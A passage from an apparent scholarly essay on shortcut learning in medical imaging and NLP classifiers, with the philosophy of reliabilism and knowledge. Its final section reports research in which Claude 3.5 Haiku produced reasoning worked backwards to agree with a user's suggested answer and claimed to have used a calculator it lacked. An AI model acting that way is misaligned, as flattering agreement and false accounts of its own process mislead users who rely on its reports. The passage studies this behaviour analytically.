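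Boge thinks this problem will be milder for systems that can explain their findings in intelligible words, which an image classifier can't do. He also notes that to deal with a Clever Hans, researchers need some idea of which features the model could be relying on. This makes it hard in practice to tell whether a network has discovered an unknown law or relies on an unknown quirk of the scanner. In both cases, it will have high scores and baffling explanations.

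### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social rather than a biological category. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray and CT results held up fairly well on data from other hospitals.

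To find the cue, the researchers then tested whether other facts about the patients could predict race without any image, and whether networks could still predict it after the brightest pixels, which include dense bone, were dimmed.

| Suspected explanation | What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different illnesses | Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
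| Breast tissue | Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Several of these together | Age, sex, diagnoses and build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest pixels dimmed | 0.95 to 0.96 |

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the search for a location in more detail. The researchers divided chest X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, so a marker in one corner could not be the whole explanation. Networks given only one square scored between 0.60 and 0.88. The published paper says that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole, which fits the results for the top row (0.87 to 0.88) but somewhat overstates those for the middle row (0.81 to 0.82).

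Networks also did well on X-rays filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. At the other extreme, networks did better than chance on images shrunk to four pixels by four. The researchers could not find any region, level of detail or single patient characteristic that explained the result.

The researchers doubted that the way hospitals took the X-rays explained the networks' performance. The networks also worked at other hospitals, and when trained on X-rays from a single hospital or type of equipment. In two of the collections, all the patients had been X-rayed in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

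Later work casts doubt on that presumption. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether race could be identified from counts of how many pixels have each shade of grey. These counts show no anatomy because they discard every pixel's position. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that it could. This fits the result for the tiny pictures, because sixteen pixels show very little of a chest but still show the X-ray's overall brightness.

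Sutariya and Petersen also report that William Lotter traced a major part of the ability to technical settings, such as the view position. Lotter's paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), links the same settings to the underdiagnosis of some groups. The view position includes whether the beam entered from the front or the back, which often depends on whether the patient was well enough to stand. If patients of different races differ in how often they are X-rayed in bed, the view will carry information about race. If this happens at many hospitals, the network could pass an external test without detecting any difference between bodies. This explains part of the result, but nobody has shown that it explains an AUC as high as 0.97.

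*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and this ability did not generalize well. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race from other characteristics that differed between the groups. A cardiologist would have expected these results, because hearts are known to change with age and differ between the sexes, while standard ultrasound measurements hardly vary with race.

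None of this shows that a network trained to diagnose disease uses race to do it. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the last layer of such a network and trained the new layer to predict race. It achieved AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, so the rest of the network did contain information about race. But Sutariya and Petersen describe a study in which diagnostic networks contained about as much of this information as a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little.

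Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On outside data, the AUC for reading race from a diagnostic network fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed (0.742 and 0.738). They therefore recommend cropping, but the benefit was small and didn't appear on data from the original source, where the AUC for race was 0.639 without cropping and 0.641 with it.

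### Beer, beans and knees

In a study published in December 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained a standard network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers attributed these results to confounding variables, such as differences in X-ray equipment between the places where patients were scanned, rather than to any effect of diet on the knee.

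Dartmouth Health's announcement describes the results as "highly accurate", which overstates an AUC of 0.63. A program can reach that score with very little information. Suppose two clinics each scan 1,000 patients, and 70% of patients at the first avoid refried beans, compared with 45% at the second. A program that recognised the clinic from its equipment, and used no other information about the patient, would predict who avoids refried beans with an AUC of 0.63.

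With these invented numbers, the program's output is weak evidence that a patient avoids beans, because patients who avoid them are about 1.7 times as likely as other patients to have been X-rayed at the first clinic. The output provides no information about knees, and someone who already knew which clinic the patient attended would learn nothing more from it.

Beer is a slightly harder case because a knee X-ray may well show the patient's sex, and men drink more beer on average. Part of the 0.73 could then come from real anatomy, even if beer has no effect on the knee.

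Peter Schilling, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that models can see patterns humans can't, but some of these patterns are neither meaningful nor reliable. The beans example illustrates this well because the claim is so implausible. Implausibility is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it can't settle whether a pattern is meaningful, since many radiologists would have said that reading race from an X-ray was just as implausible.

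### Irises and retinas

Several researchers had reported that programs could tell men from women by the texture of the iris. In *Gender-from-Iris or Gender-from-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) examined whether make-up was helping the programs do this. Mascara thickens and darkens the lashes, which can cover part of the iris in a picture. After accounting for make-up and ensuring that no person appeared in both the training and the test pictures, they found that sex was much harder to predict from the iris than earlier work had suggested.

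Mascara is good evidence of a person's sex where mostly women wear it, so many of the earlier programs' answers may have been right for a reason people can understand. Those answers were still poor evidence that men's and women's irises differ.

Poplin and colleagues (2018) predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no visible difference between male and female retinas. Mascara can't explain this result, because the retina is at the back of the eye. Korot and colleagues (2021) also predicted sex from retinal photographs, and found that their model was less accurate for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that provides sharp central vision. This suggests that some of the signal is in or near the fovea, but it isn't conclusive, because diseased eyes may also be harder to photograph well.

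A heatmap centred on the fovea would not settle the matter either. According to *Mask of Truth*, a study in which researchers hid parts of medical images, a model may focus on the correct region of a retinal photograph and still use the wrong feature. Even so, the case for a real difference is much stronger for the retina than for the iris, because the most obvious artefact has been ruled out and more than one group has found the effect.

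### What "spurious" can mean

People often call all of these cues "spurious", but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 65 papers used the word. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises from chance or a third factor rather than from one variable causing the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom check for causes, and tend to call a correlation spurious because it seems irrelevant to the task, doesn't hold on new data, isn't what a human would use, or does harm.

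A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is so stable that someone without a view of the sky could use it with confidence.

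The chest tube in Zech and colleagues' example of a collapsed lung is the reverse. The connection is causal, because doctors insert the tube to treat the collapse, and a human would use it too. But it is unstable. It fails in an emergency department, where a model that relied on it could do serious harm. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, defines shortcuts as signals that are non-causal, irrelevant to the task and unstable. Its first example is the use of chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung, which doesn't fit the definition's requirement that the signal be non-causal.

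If retinas do differ between the sexes, a model that uses the difference relies on a cue that is causal and probably stable, but not human-like. Bell and Wang observe that requiring human-like cues is hard to reconcile with the hope that medical AI will outperform doctors. A model restricted to what doctors already look for could be faster or more consistent than they are, but they would learn nothing new from it.

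An MIT article republished by Everyday AI reports that the models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest "fairness gaps" in diagnosis. If a model uses race to make a diagnosis and misses more disease in Black patients as a result, it does harm even if the cue is stable. Whether this causes the gaps is disputed. Sutariya and Petersen note that differences of this kind tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

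Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is largely in the eye of the beholder, and they are right that whether a cue is called spurious depends on who is judging it. But once someone has specified their target and their hospital, whether the cue is evidence there is a factual question that they can answer by measuring its likelihood ratio.

### Telling an artefact from a discovery

The easiest test is whether the cue still works at other sites. In heart ultrasound, the cue for sex did and the cue for race did not. Failure suggests an artefact, because a real anatomical sign should still work at another hospital unless the patients or equipment are very different. Success is weaker evidence that the cue is real, because the outside data may share the artefact. DeGrave and colleagues warned of this, and it may be true of view position in chest X-rays.

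Buckner recommends triangulation, which means asking the same question by several methods and putting more trust in an answer that they share. He suggests trying different kinds of network on the same data. This would help expose artefacts from one network design, but not artefacts in the images, since different networks will learn the same scanner quirk, just as they learned the same non-robust features studied by Ilyas and colleagues. Using a different instrument would be better. If men's and women's retinas differ in shape, a scan that measures retinal depth should show the difference as well as a photograph does.

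Controlled acquisition deals with scanner quirks more directly. Researchers could X-ray all the patients on one machine, with the same settings, view and software, or assign patients to machines at random. If a model could still pick out the beer drinkers, the equipment could not be the reason. Gichoya and colleagues partly did this by training on X-rays from one hospital or one type of equipment. But they used existing records, in which staff had already decided who would be X-rayed standing up and who in bed.

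These tests can rule out the equipment without identifying what is responsible. To identify the cause, researchers need to trace a route from the target to the cue, and then from the cue to the output. Boge describes a particle physics example of the second step. Researchers had trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They suspected that it was calculating the particle's mass from simpler measurements, so they reweighted the data until the mass no longer distinguished one kind of collision from the other. In one simulation, the network's performance then fell to chance. In another, it fell to chance only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off, so the two quantities together accounted for all of the network's performance.

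Something similar might be possible for X-rays. *RoentMod* is a model that alters chest X-rays so that researchers can look for shortcuts. If they changed only the suspected sign and the output of the model being tested changed too, they would know that it used the sign. They would still need a separate study of patients to find out why the sign is associated with the disease.

Buckner would go further and ask whether people can use the feature to change things. Some networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule. He argues that if chemists could alter such a pattern and get the fold they wanted, it would be hard to dismiss the pattern as a mere artefact. Success of this kind is strong evidence, but it is too much to require in every case. Nobody can alter a person's sex to see whether the retina changes, and astronomers learn a great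 deal about stars they can't manipulate.

A proposed explanation can also be tested by what else it predicts. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that the outputs of explanation methods should be made testable in this way so that they can contribute to science. "The fovea is on average deeper in one sex" is a better hypothesis than "The model looks at the fovea" because someone could find it false by measuring a few hundred eyes that the model has never seen. For the knees, if beer affects the joint, heavy drinkers should look more different from abstainers than light drinkers do, among patients of the same sex scanned on the same machine. If the equipment explanation is right, the network should do no better than chance among those patients.

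## Whether a reliable model that uses the wrong features gives knowledge

Researchers can need years to find out whether a cue is an artefact or a real sign of the target. Meanwhile, a model that relies on the cue may keep giving correct answers. Philosophers disagree about whether people who believe those answers know that they are true.

### Justification from a good record

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that this view fits many everyday judgements. Eyesight and memory mostly lead people to the truth, while wishful thinking and guesswork often don't. The process can make some mistakes. The theory doesn't specify exactly what share of the beliefs must be true, but it has to be well over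 half.

On the simplest version of reliabilism, people can have justified beliefs without any idea why the process that produced them works. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief obviously unjustified, even though it came from a reliable faculty. A doctor who trusted an untested program that happened to be accurate would be in much the same position.

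Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that researchers can still be justified in believing a result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. They call their version computational reliabilism, and it asks more of people than Goldman's did, because researchers must also have reasons to think the process reliable. Norman would fail this test. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

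- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the theory to medical AI. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, staff are justified in trusting a dose even though nobody can say how the program reached it. Durán and Jongsma doubt that heatmaps can provide this trust, because the program that draws the heatmap is as opaque as the program it is meant to explain. This objection is fair against heatmaps used alone, but weaker against tests that delete or paste a cue, since the results of those tests don't depend on any heatmap being right.

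### A shortcut as a warning of future errors

A reliabilist objects to a model's use of a copyright tag or a laterality marker only if it makes the model unreliable. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, attributes this position to Mishra, who replied to Durán and Jongsma in *Transparent AI* (2021). On Mishra's view, a worrying heatmap matters only insofar as the model's use of the highlighted features leads to errors in practice. If the tags keep appearing on images of horses, the horse classifier stays reliable and its users stay justified in believing its predictions. Once users discover the tag, they know where to expect mistakes if this changes.

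A shortcut is one of several warnings that a model may be unreliable. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan sort the threats to a model's reliability by when they arise.

A model's score on a large test set will probably be close to its true accuracy on new cases from the same source, but this statistical guarantee no longer holds if developers looked at the test data while choosing the model.

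After a model is deployed, the cases it is used on may change. Many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A model's predictions can also change the outcome being predicted, as when a forecast of infections leads a government to alter its lockdown rules. Grote and colleagues also count shortcuts and adversarial attacks as problems at the deployment stage. They add that, outside textbook examples, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a particular correlation makes a model more or less fragile.

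The last threats arise when doctors, judges and other users fit the model into their work. They usually have other evidence to combine with the model's output, so an accurate model may still lead to worse decisions. Ideally, researchers would run randomised trials to test whether doctors decide better with the model than without it.

Grote and colleagues use this last stage to criticise computational reliabilism. Two of its four sources, past record and expert judgement, depend on settled standards in a field for using such tools. But experts still disagree about how much weight a judge should give an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the good standing it is supposed to establish. This objection seems strongest for new uses. A hospital with several years of checked results from its own patients has a record that doesn't depend on anyone's general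 opinion of machine learning.

### A classifier for criminal faces

Some reliabilists think high accuracy isn't enough for knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network's AUC was 0.954, which Durán treats as accuracy of about 95%, although the two measures differ. When Wu and Zhang randomly shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as a sign that the original result was not due to overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training examples.

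Durán denies that anyone is justified in calling a person a criminal on the basis of this network's output. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network has no information about, and no accepted theory connects crime with the distance between someone's eyes. Durán therefore counts links with scientific knowledge as evidence of a model's reliability, along with technical performance, open debate and replication.

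The verdict is right, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's definition, on which a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network were right about 95% of new faces, it would be reliable by this definition even without a theory. The missing theory is better understood as a reason to doubt that the network would be as accurate on photographs outside this collection, a doubt that Durán shares. The test with shuffled labels doesn't remove this doubt, because shuffling destroys the link between the labels and everything else in the photographs, including any difference in how people took them. A network that relied on such a difference would fail on shuffled labels too.

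Durán also accepts that a model may be reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Its American record was a weak reason for Danish doctors to trust it, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

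### The stopped clock and the Blue Bus

Vandenburgh thinks justification is too low a standard for trusting a model. Suppose a hospital's COVID-19 detector is accurate in practice but relies partly on the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that the hospital should not trust it, because its users can't know that its outputs are true.

The argument starts from an old example about a clock that stopped at 8:14. Someone who glances at it at exactly 8:14 forms a true belief about the time, and the belief is justified because reading clocks is normally reliable. Yet most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time, because the clock's reading doesn't depend on the actual time and is right by luck. Such examples are called Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier, who used similar ones in 1963 to show that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

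Vandenburgh notes that the clock case is an imperfect match for shortcuts. Reading a clock is a sound method, and the bad luck comes from the surroundings, whereas a shortcut is part of the method. The comparison is also too harsh on most shortcuts, as was the one with White's stuck fuel gauge.

Vandenburgh's second comparison is a hypothetical court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The bus was probably a Blue Bus, but few people think a court should hold the company liable on this evidence alone. The figure contains no information about this particular crash. Vandenburgh suggests that a reliable model may give its users the same sort of evidence.

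This comparison works best for a program whose output hardly depends on its input. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98% of the time. Vandenburgh uses much the same example. A doctor who knows the 2% rate can be 98% confident, before running the program, that a patient doesn't have the disease.

A copyright tag is different because it is a feature of the individual picture, which other pictures may lack. In the bus case, it would be more like a smear of blue paint on the car that was hit. The paint is evidence about that particular crash, although paint can mislead and a court might want more evidence.

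### Could the output easily have been wrong?

Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to explain what the clock reader lacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, its main defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa. They hold that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A belief is unsafe if the person also forms it in a "nearby possible world" where it is false. Nearby possible worlds are ways things could have gone that are much like the way they did go. The clock reader could easily have looked up a minute later and still believed that it was 8:14. Williamson and Sosa allow no such errors in any nearby world, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones.

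Applied to a shortcut, the argument runs as follows:

1. The detector correctly reports COVID-19 in a patient, relying on the position of the shoulders.
2. The patient could easily have been healthy and sat in the same position.
3. The detector would then have reported COVID-19 anyway.
4. The belief that this patient has COVID-19 could therefore easily have been false, so it isn't knowledge.

The third step has to be tested by experiment. In DeGrave and colleagues' test, moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray didn't change the network's answer. Showing that a cue influences the score is therefore not enough; an experiment has to show that the cue can produce a positive answer when the disease is absent.

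Vandenburgh illustrates this limit with a very small model whose task is to identify whether x is 0 or 1. The model also receives y, which is 0 or 1 and is irrelevant to the task. It calculates x + 0.3xy and outputs "1" if the total is above 0.5.

| x | y | x + 0.3xy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, an attribution method could reasonably attribute part of the total to y. But the model is right in every row, so its answers are as safe as they could be. Vandenburgh concludes that a bad heatmap, or proof that a model represents an irrelevant feature, is only defeasible evidence that something is wrong. The same is true of a classifier that adds a few points for a tag to pictures it would have labelled "horse" anyway, provided the tag never pushes a picture of a car over the threshold.

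The safety condition therefore doesn't count against machine learning in general. In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod uses examples to argue that beliefs based on a model's outputs can be both safe and sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.

### Fake barns and unfavourable hospitals

A model can also use the right features and still give unsafe answers. In Goldman's classic example, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry is driving through the countryside, points at a barn and says, "That's a barn." He is right, and he can see it clearly. But all the other "barns" in the area are façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry could easily have pointed at one of those, so many philosophers say that he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

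Vandenburgh describes a detector that recognises COVID-19 from real signs of illness but can't tell it from SARS, a related disease. Where SARS is almost unknown, this does no harm. In a hospital with many SARS patients, every report of COVID-19 is unsafe, including the correct ones, since the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

The earlier calculations already cover some of this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the detector flags everyone with either disease and nobody else. One hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have COVID-19 and one has SARS. About 99% of the detector's positive reports there are correct, and the likelihood ratio is 900. A second hospital also has 1,000 patients and 100 cases of COVID-19, but 50 of its patients have SARS. Only 67% of the positive reports there are correct, and the likelihood ratio is 18. A doctor using the second hospital's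 figures would already be less confident in a positive report, without asking whether anyone had knowledge.

Vandenburgh says that in such cases the process is reliable overall and the problem is local. A reliabilist can reply that the relevant kind of reliability was always local. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Stefan Buijsman. He holds that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as the range of circumstances is wide enough to rule out the output being right by accident. This view brings back the problem of choosing the reference population, but it explains the SARS case without adding a new condition.

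### Which alternatives are nearby?

The argument about shoulders depends on its second step, that the patient could easily have been healthy in the same position. Judging this requires a standard for which cases count as "nearby", and defenders of safety don't agree on one. Williamson doesn't offer an independent standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012), he thinks that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows. On his view, safety may help to describe knowledge, but nobody can use it to settle a disputed case.

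An article on the philosopher John Hawthorne, 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology*, lists several things that people mean by a close case, including similarity, chance and what is normal. These can give different answers for a single picture. Take a tagged horse picture from the invented archive, where 40 of the 42 tagged pictures showed horses:

- If close means similar, a picture with the same tag and a cow in place of the horse is close, so the answer "horse" is unsafe.
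- If it means normal, the answer may be safe, because the people who use this tag normally photograph horses.
- If it means likely enough to worry about, someone has to decide whether an error rate of about 5% is too high.

Vandenburgh considers measuring closeness by comparing pixels, but rejects the idea for good reasons. If a patient sat a few centimetres to one side, the pixels would be very different, though hardly anything about the world would have changed. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two files would have identical pixels, even though such a swap is a remote possibility in most hospitals.

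Vandenburgh seems to use two standards, rather than pixels, to decide which possibilities are nearby. If a model identifies gulls by the water around them, Vandenburgh calls its answers unsafe because a warbler could have been in front of the same water, even if gulls and water go together so often that the model is very reliable. In the SARS case, however, a possibility is nearby only if it is probable enough given the output. If warblers seldom go near water, that standard makes a warbler there as remote a possibility as a SARS patient in an ordinary hospital. Vandenburgh acknowledges in a note that animals and backgrounds aren't independent, but suggests treating them as separate because someone could change either one alone. However, someone could also put up a façade in place of Henry's barn in an ordinary county, even though nobody does.

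The probability standard also makes the answers that came from the shortcut the safer ones, which Vandenburgh would probably not welcome. In the invented archive, 5% of the "horse" answers for tagged pictures were wrong, compared with 26% for untagged ones.

A threshold creates a further difficulty, because whether a possibility counts as nearby depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose that anything with a probability above 5% is nearby, and that ten small companies each run 2% of the city's buses. The possibility that a bus from one of the ten caused the crash is nearby, since its probability is 20%, but the possibility that a specific small company's bus caused it is not, since its probability is only 2%.

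### Should confidence fall if the probability stays the same?

Even if Vandenburgh is right that an output based on a shortcut doesn't give knowledge, it doesn't follow that anyone should be less confident in that output. If the librarian with the list of "horse" answers dropped from 78% confidence to 50% because the answers weren't knowledge, the librarian would underestimate how many of the pictures showed horses.

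If the closeness of possible cases is a matter of probability, an output that loses its safety is more likely to be wrong, and the likelihood ratio already accounts for this. If closeness is something else, an output can lose its safety and still be as likely to be true as before. Either way, the safety condition gives no extra reason to lower one's confidence in the output.

Vandenburgh's conclusion is about trust, defined as treating an output as enough for belief without further inquiry. Many philosophers hold that people should believe something outright, or act on it, only if they know it. The court in the Blue Bus case can be 80% confident and still refuse to fine the company, and it should look for a witness. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a positive result rested on the patient's posture has a reason to order a laboratory test, even if such results have usually been right.

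This is good advice when a test is cheap, but less convincing as a rule for every decision. If no further test exists and 99 in 100 such results have been right in that hospital, it would be hard to defend withholding a harmless treatment because the doctor doesn't strictly know the diagnosis. Doctors seldom have that kind of certainty from any source.

### Reliable correlations in medicine

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review of published work, reports the argument that opaque models are not radically new, because doctors successfully used aspirin against pain before anyone understood how it worked. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them.

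These examples support trusting a model whose workings are unknown more than they support trusting one with a known shortcut. Researchers can find out that aspirin relieves pain by giving it to some patients and not to others, even if they can't say how it works. With a shortcut, they usually understand the mechanism well enough to see that the cue might lose its connection with the disease. As with aspirin, the model still needs to be tested in the conditions where it will be used.

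Human experts may also use shortcuts. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that irrelevant features can influence people's judgements without their noticing. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can cite plaques on a scan, years of training and a good record, but can't be sure that nothing else affected the diagnosis. People still have good reason to trust the neuroradiologist. Peters nevertheless wants developers to test their models in several ways and provide reasonably faithful explanations, and doesn't conclude that reliability is all that matters.

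If a radiologist turned out to have been swayed by the name of the referring hospital, colleagues would probably hide the names and have the radiologist reread a sample of the scans. They would have no reason to declare every past diagnosis worthless. This suggests that a similar response is sensible when a model is found to rely on a shortcut.

### Decisions made for relevant reasons

A final objection concerns the people affected by a model's outputs. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why reliabilism is not enough* that people who use machine learning have mostly adopted reliabilism without saying so. They think reliabilism fails wherever using a model needs a moral justification, and that such uses require sound human procedures around the outputs. Vandenburgh cites them to support the view that someone facing a life-altering decision can reasonably expect it to rest on features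 relevant to their own case, and expect somebody to be accountable for it.

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and ranks two patients with a model that relies partly on which scanner took the X-ray. The patient who loses the bed because of the scanner has a complaint: nobody could give them a reason that had to do with their illness. This complaint holds even if the model ranks most pairs of patients correctly, including this pair.

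The complaint isn't always decisive. If staff use a portable scanner for patients too ill to move, its use is evidence about the illness. And if the only alternative sends more of the wrong patients to intensive care, those patients have a complaint too. The complaint is strongest when a model's errors repeatedly fall on the same group, or when the relevant facts would have been easy to check. It doesn't apply to horse pictures, because we don't owe a photograph anything.

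Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief in an output doesn't by itself justify acting on it. They give the example of a program that correctly detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Even if they accept the same estimate, some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Vandenburgh adds that moral criticism of a model can't replace assessing how well it works, since much of the criticism depends on that assessment. A family whose baby's treatment was influenced by a program would want to know how often the program was right and who decided to follow it.

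## Correct answers from language and image-text models that bypass the question

Unlike a classifier, which outputs only a label, a language model can write out an argument for its answer. Even if the argument is valid and its conclusion true, it may have played no part in producing the answer. A simpler version of this problem appeared in programs that only had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

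### Judging sentences by their shared words

In natural language inference, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words as the first premise but does not imply that hypothesis.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were labeling a hypothesis as following from its premise whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In MNLI, the collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs used for training, this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, an accuracy of 89% on the pairs it covers.

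To find out whether programs used the rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis contains only words from the premise. It follows from the premise in half of them. The best known of the four programs they tested was BERT, a language model that scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the rule gave the right answer:

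| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Accuracy when it follows | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | 95% | 16% |
| A run of consecutive words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

BERT's answer "it follows" therefore had a likelihood ratio of between 1.03 and 1.17 on these pairs, so it gave almost no evidence that a hypothesis followed. The same answer would usually be right for overlapping pairs in MNLI, but mainly because 89% of those hypotheses do follow, which anyone who had noticed the overlap would already know.

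HANS is not an easy test. People recruited online scored 76% and linguists scored 97%. But the online group did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they were probably not using the shortcut HANS tests for.

Adding 30,000 similar pairs to BERT's training data raised its score to about 100% on new pairs built from the same sentence templates. But when McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training, BERT got 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow. The extra pairs still included passive sentences whose hypothesis didn't follow, so BERT may have learned another shortcut, rejecting the hypothesis for every passive sentence.

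Later work confirms that the word-overlap shortcut persists. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order but doesn't follow from it. A method for finding shortcuts and training against them raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point, though results varied widely between training runs.

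Researchers also test large language models on HANS. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) uses 3,000 pairs of each of HANS's three types alongside 3,000 ordinary pairs. A high score from a recent model would be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and the model may have trained on it. BERT's results show that a model can do well on familiar templates without having learned the general rule.

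### Agreement with a suggested answer

A model that writes out its reasoning might seem easier to check. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the reasoning started from its own conclusion. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. They added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote out an apparent calculation. The circuit analysis suggested these steps:

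1. The suggested answer activated internal features that represent "4", and the coming multiplication activated features that represent "5".
2. Together, these activated features for dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.
3. The model wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine.
4. It multiplied 0.8 by 5 and arrived at 4, in agreement with the user.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division, which moved the model's answer away from 0.8. They also changed the suggested answer, and the model consistently produced reasoning that led to the new one. When they asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, the model worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer whatever the user had suggested, though with some second-guessing.

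If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is right to one decimal place, but only by coincidence. If the user had suggested 3, the model would presumably have written 0.6.

If a model would agree with a user's suggested answer whether it was right or wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. A user who was 70% confident in the answer 4 should remain 70% confident after the model agrees, even if 4 is right, because only the user has done any calculation.

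Users seldom know whether the model can work out the answer. Suppose it can do so for half of the questions, always correctly, and adopts the user's suggestion for the rest. It will agree with every right suggestion and half of the wrong ones. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the user's confidence in the suggestion from 70% to 82%. Disagreement would be far more informative, because this model disagrees only when the suggestion is wrong.

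Leaving out the hint keeps the model from falsely agreeing with it, but doesn't make the model able to calculate. Without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have guessed the cosine, and it wrote that it had used a calculator it did not have.

Checking the written reasoning doesn't help much either. A reader can confirm that 0.8 times 5 is 4, but the doubtful step is the value of the cosine, which is given without support. The reader would need a calculator to check it, and would then no longer need the model's reasoning.

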